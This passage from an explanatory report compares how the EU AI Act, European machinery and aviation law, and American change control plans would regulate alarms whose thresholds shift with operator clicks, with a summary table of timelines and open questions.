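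- **Machinery.** The 2026 regulation has already made this move for machines. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, and these could cover an alarm that serves as a machine's safety component.
- **Aviation.** The Act does not apply its high-risk duties directly to aviation products. The Commission must take them into account when it writes new aviation rules.
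- **Network security.** The preamble to the 2024 Act says that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components, so most alert filters in security operations centres probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

Europe has no full equivalent of the American plans. Article 43 of the AI Act allows a learning system to change without a new assessment if the maker described the changes in its original documentation. But medical devices must also satisfy the Medical Devices Regulation, which has no such procedure. Afdideh and colleagues say it also remains unclear what counts as a "substantial modification".

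A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new dates can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The European Union does not specify whether the design has changed in this sense when thousands of operators' clicks have moved the threshold. One possible reading is that the design includes the update rule and so stays the same while the threshold moves, in which case an alarm could end up with a very different miss rate and remain exempt.

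| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Would it cover a threshold that moves with each click? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| American change control plans | Available now | Yes, if the alarm is a medical device and the moves could significantly affect safety | Whether testing a whole range in advance is enough |
| AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if the alarm is high-risk | Whether people must be able to see suppressed alerts |
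| AI Act, Article 15 (feedback loops) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably, if the alarm is high-risk | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| European machinery law | AI requirements due by August 2028 | Possibly, for an alarm that is a safety component | The Commission has yet to write the requirements |
| European aviation law | No direct duty under the AI Act | Only through future aviation rules | What those rules will say about learning in service |
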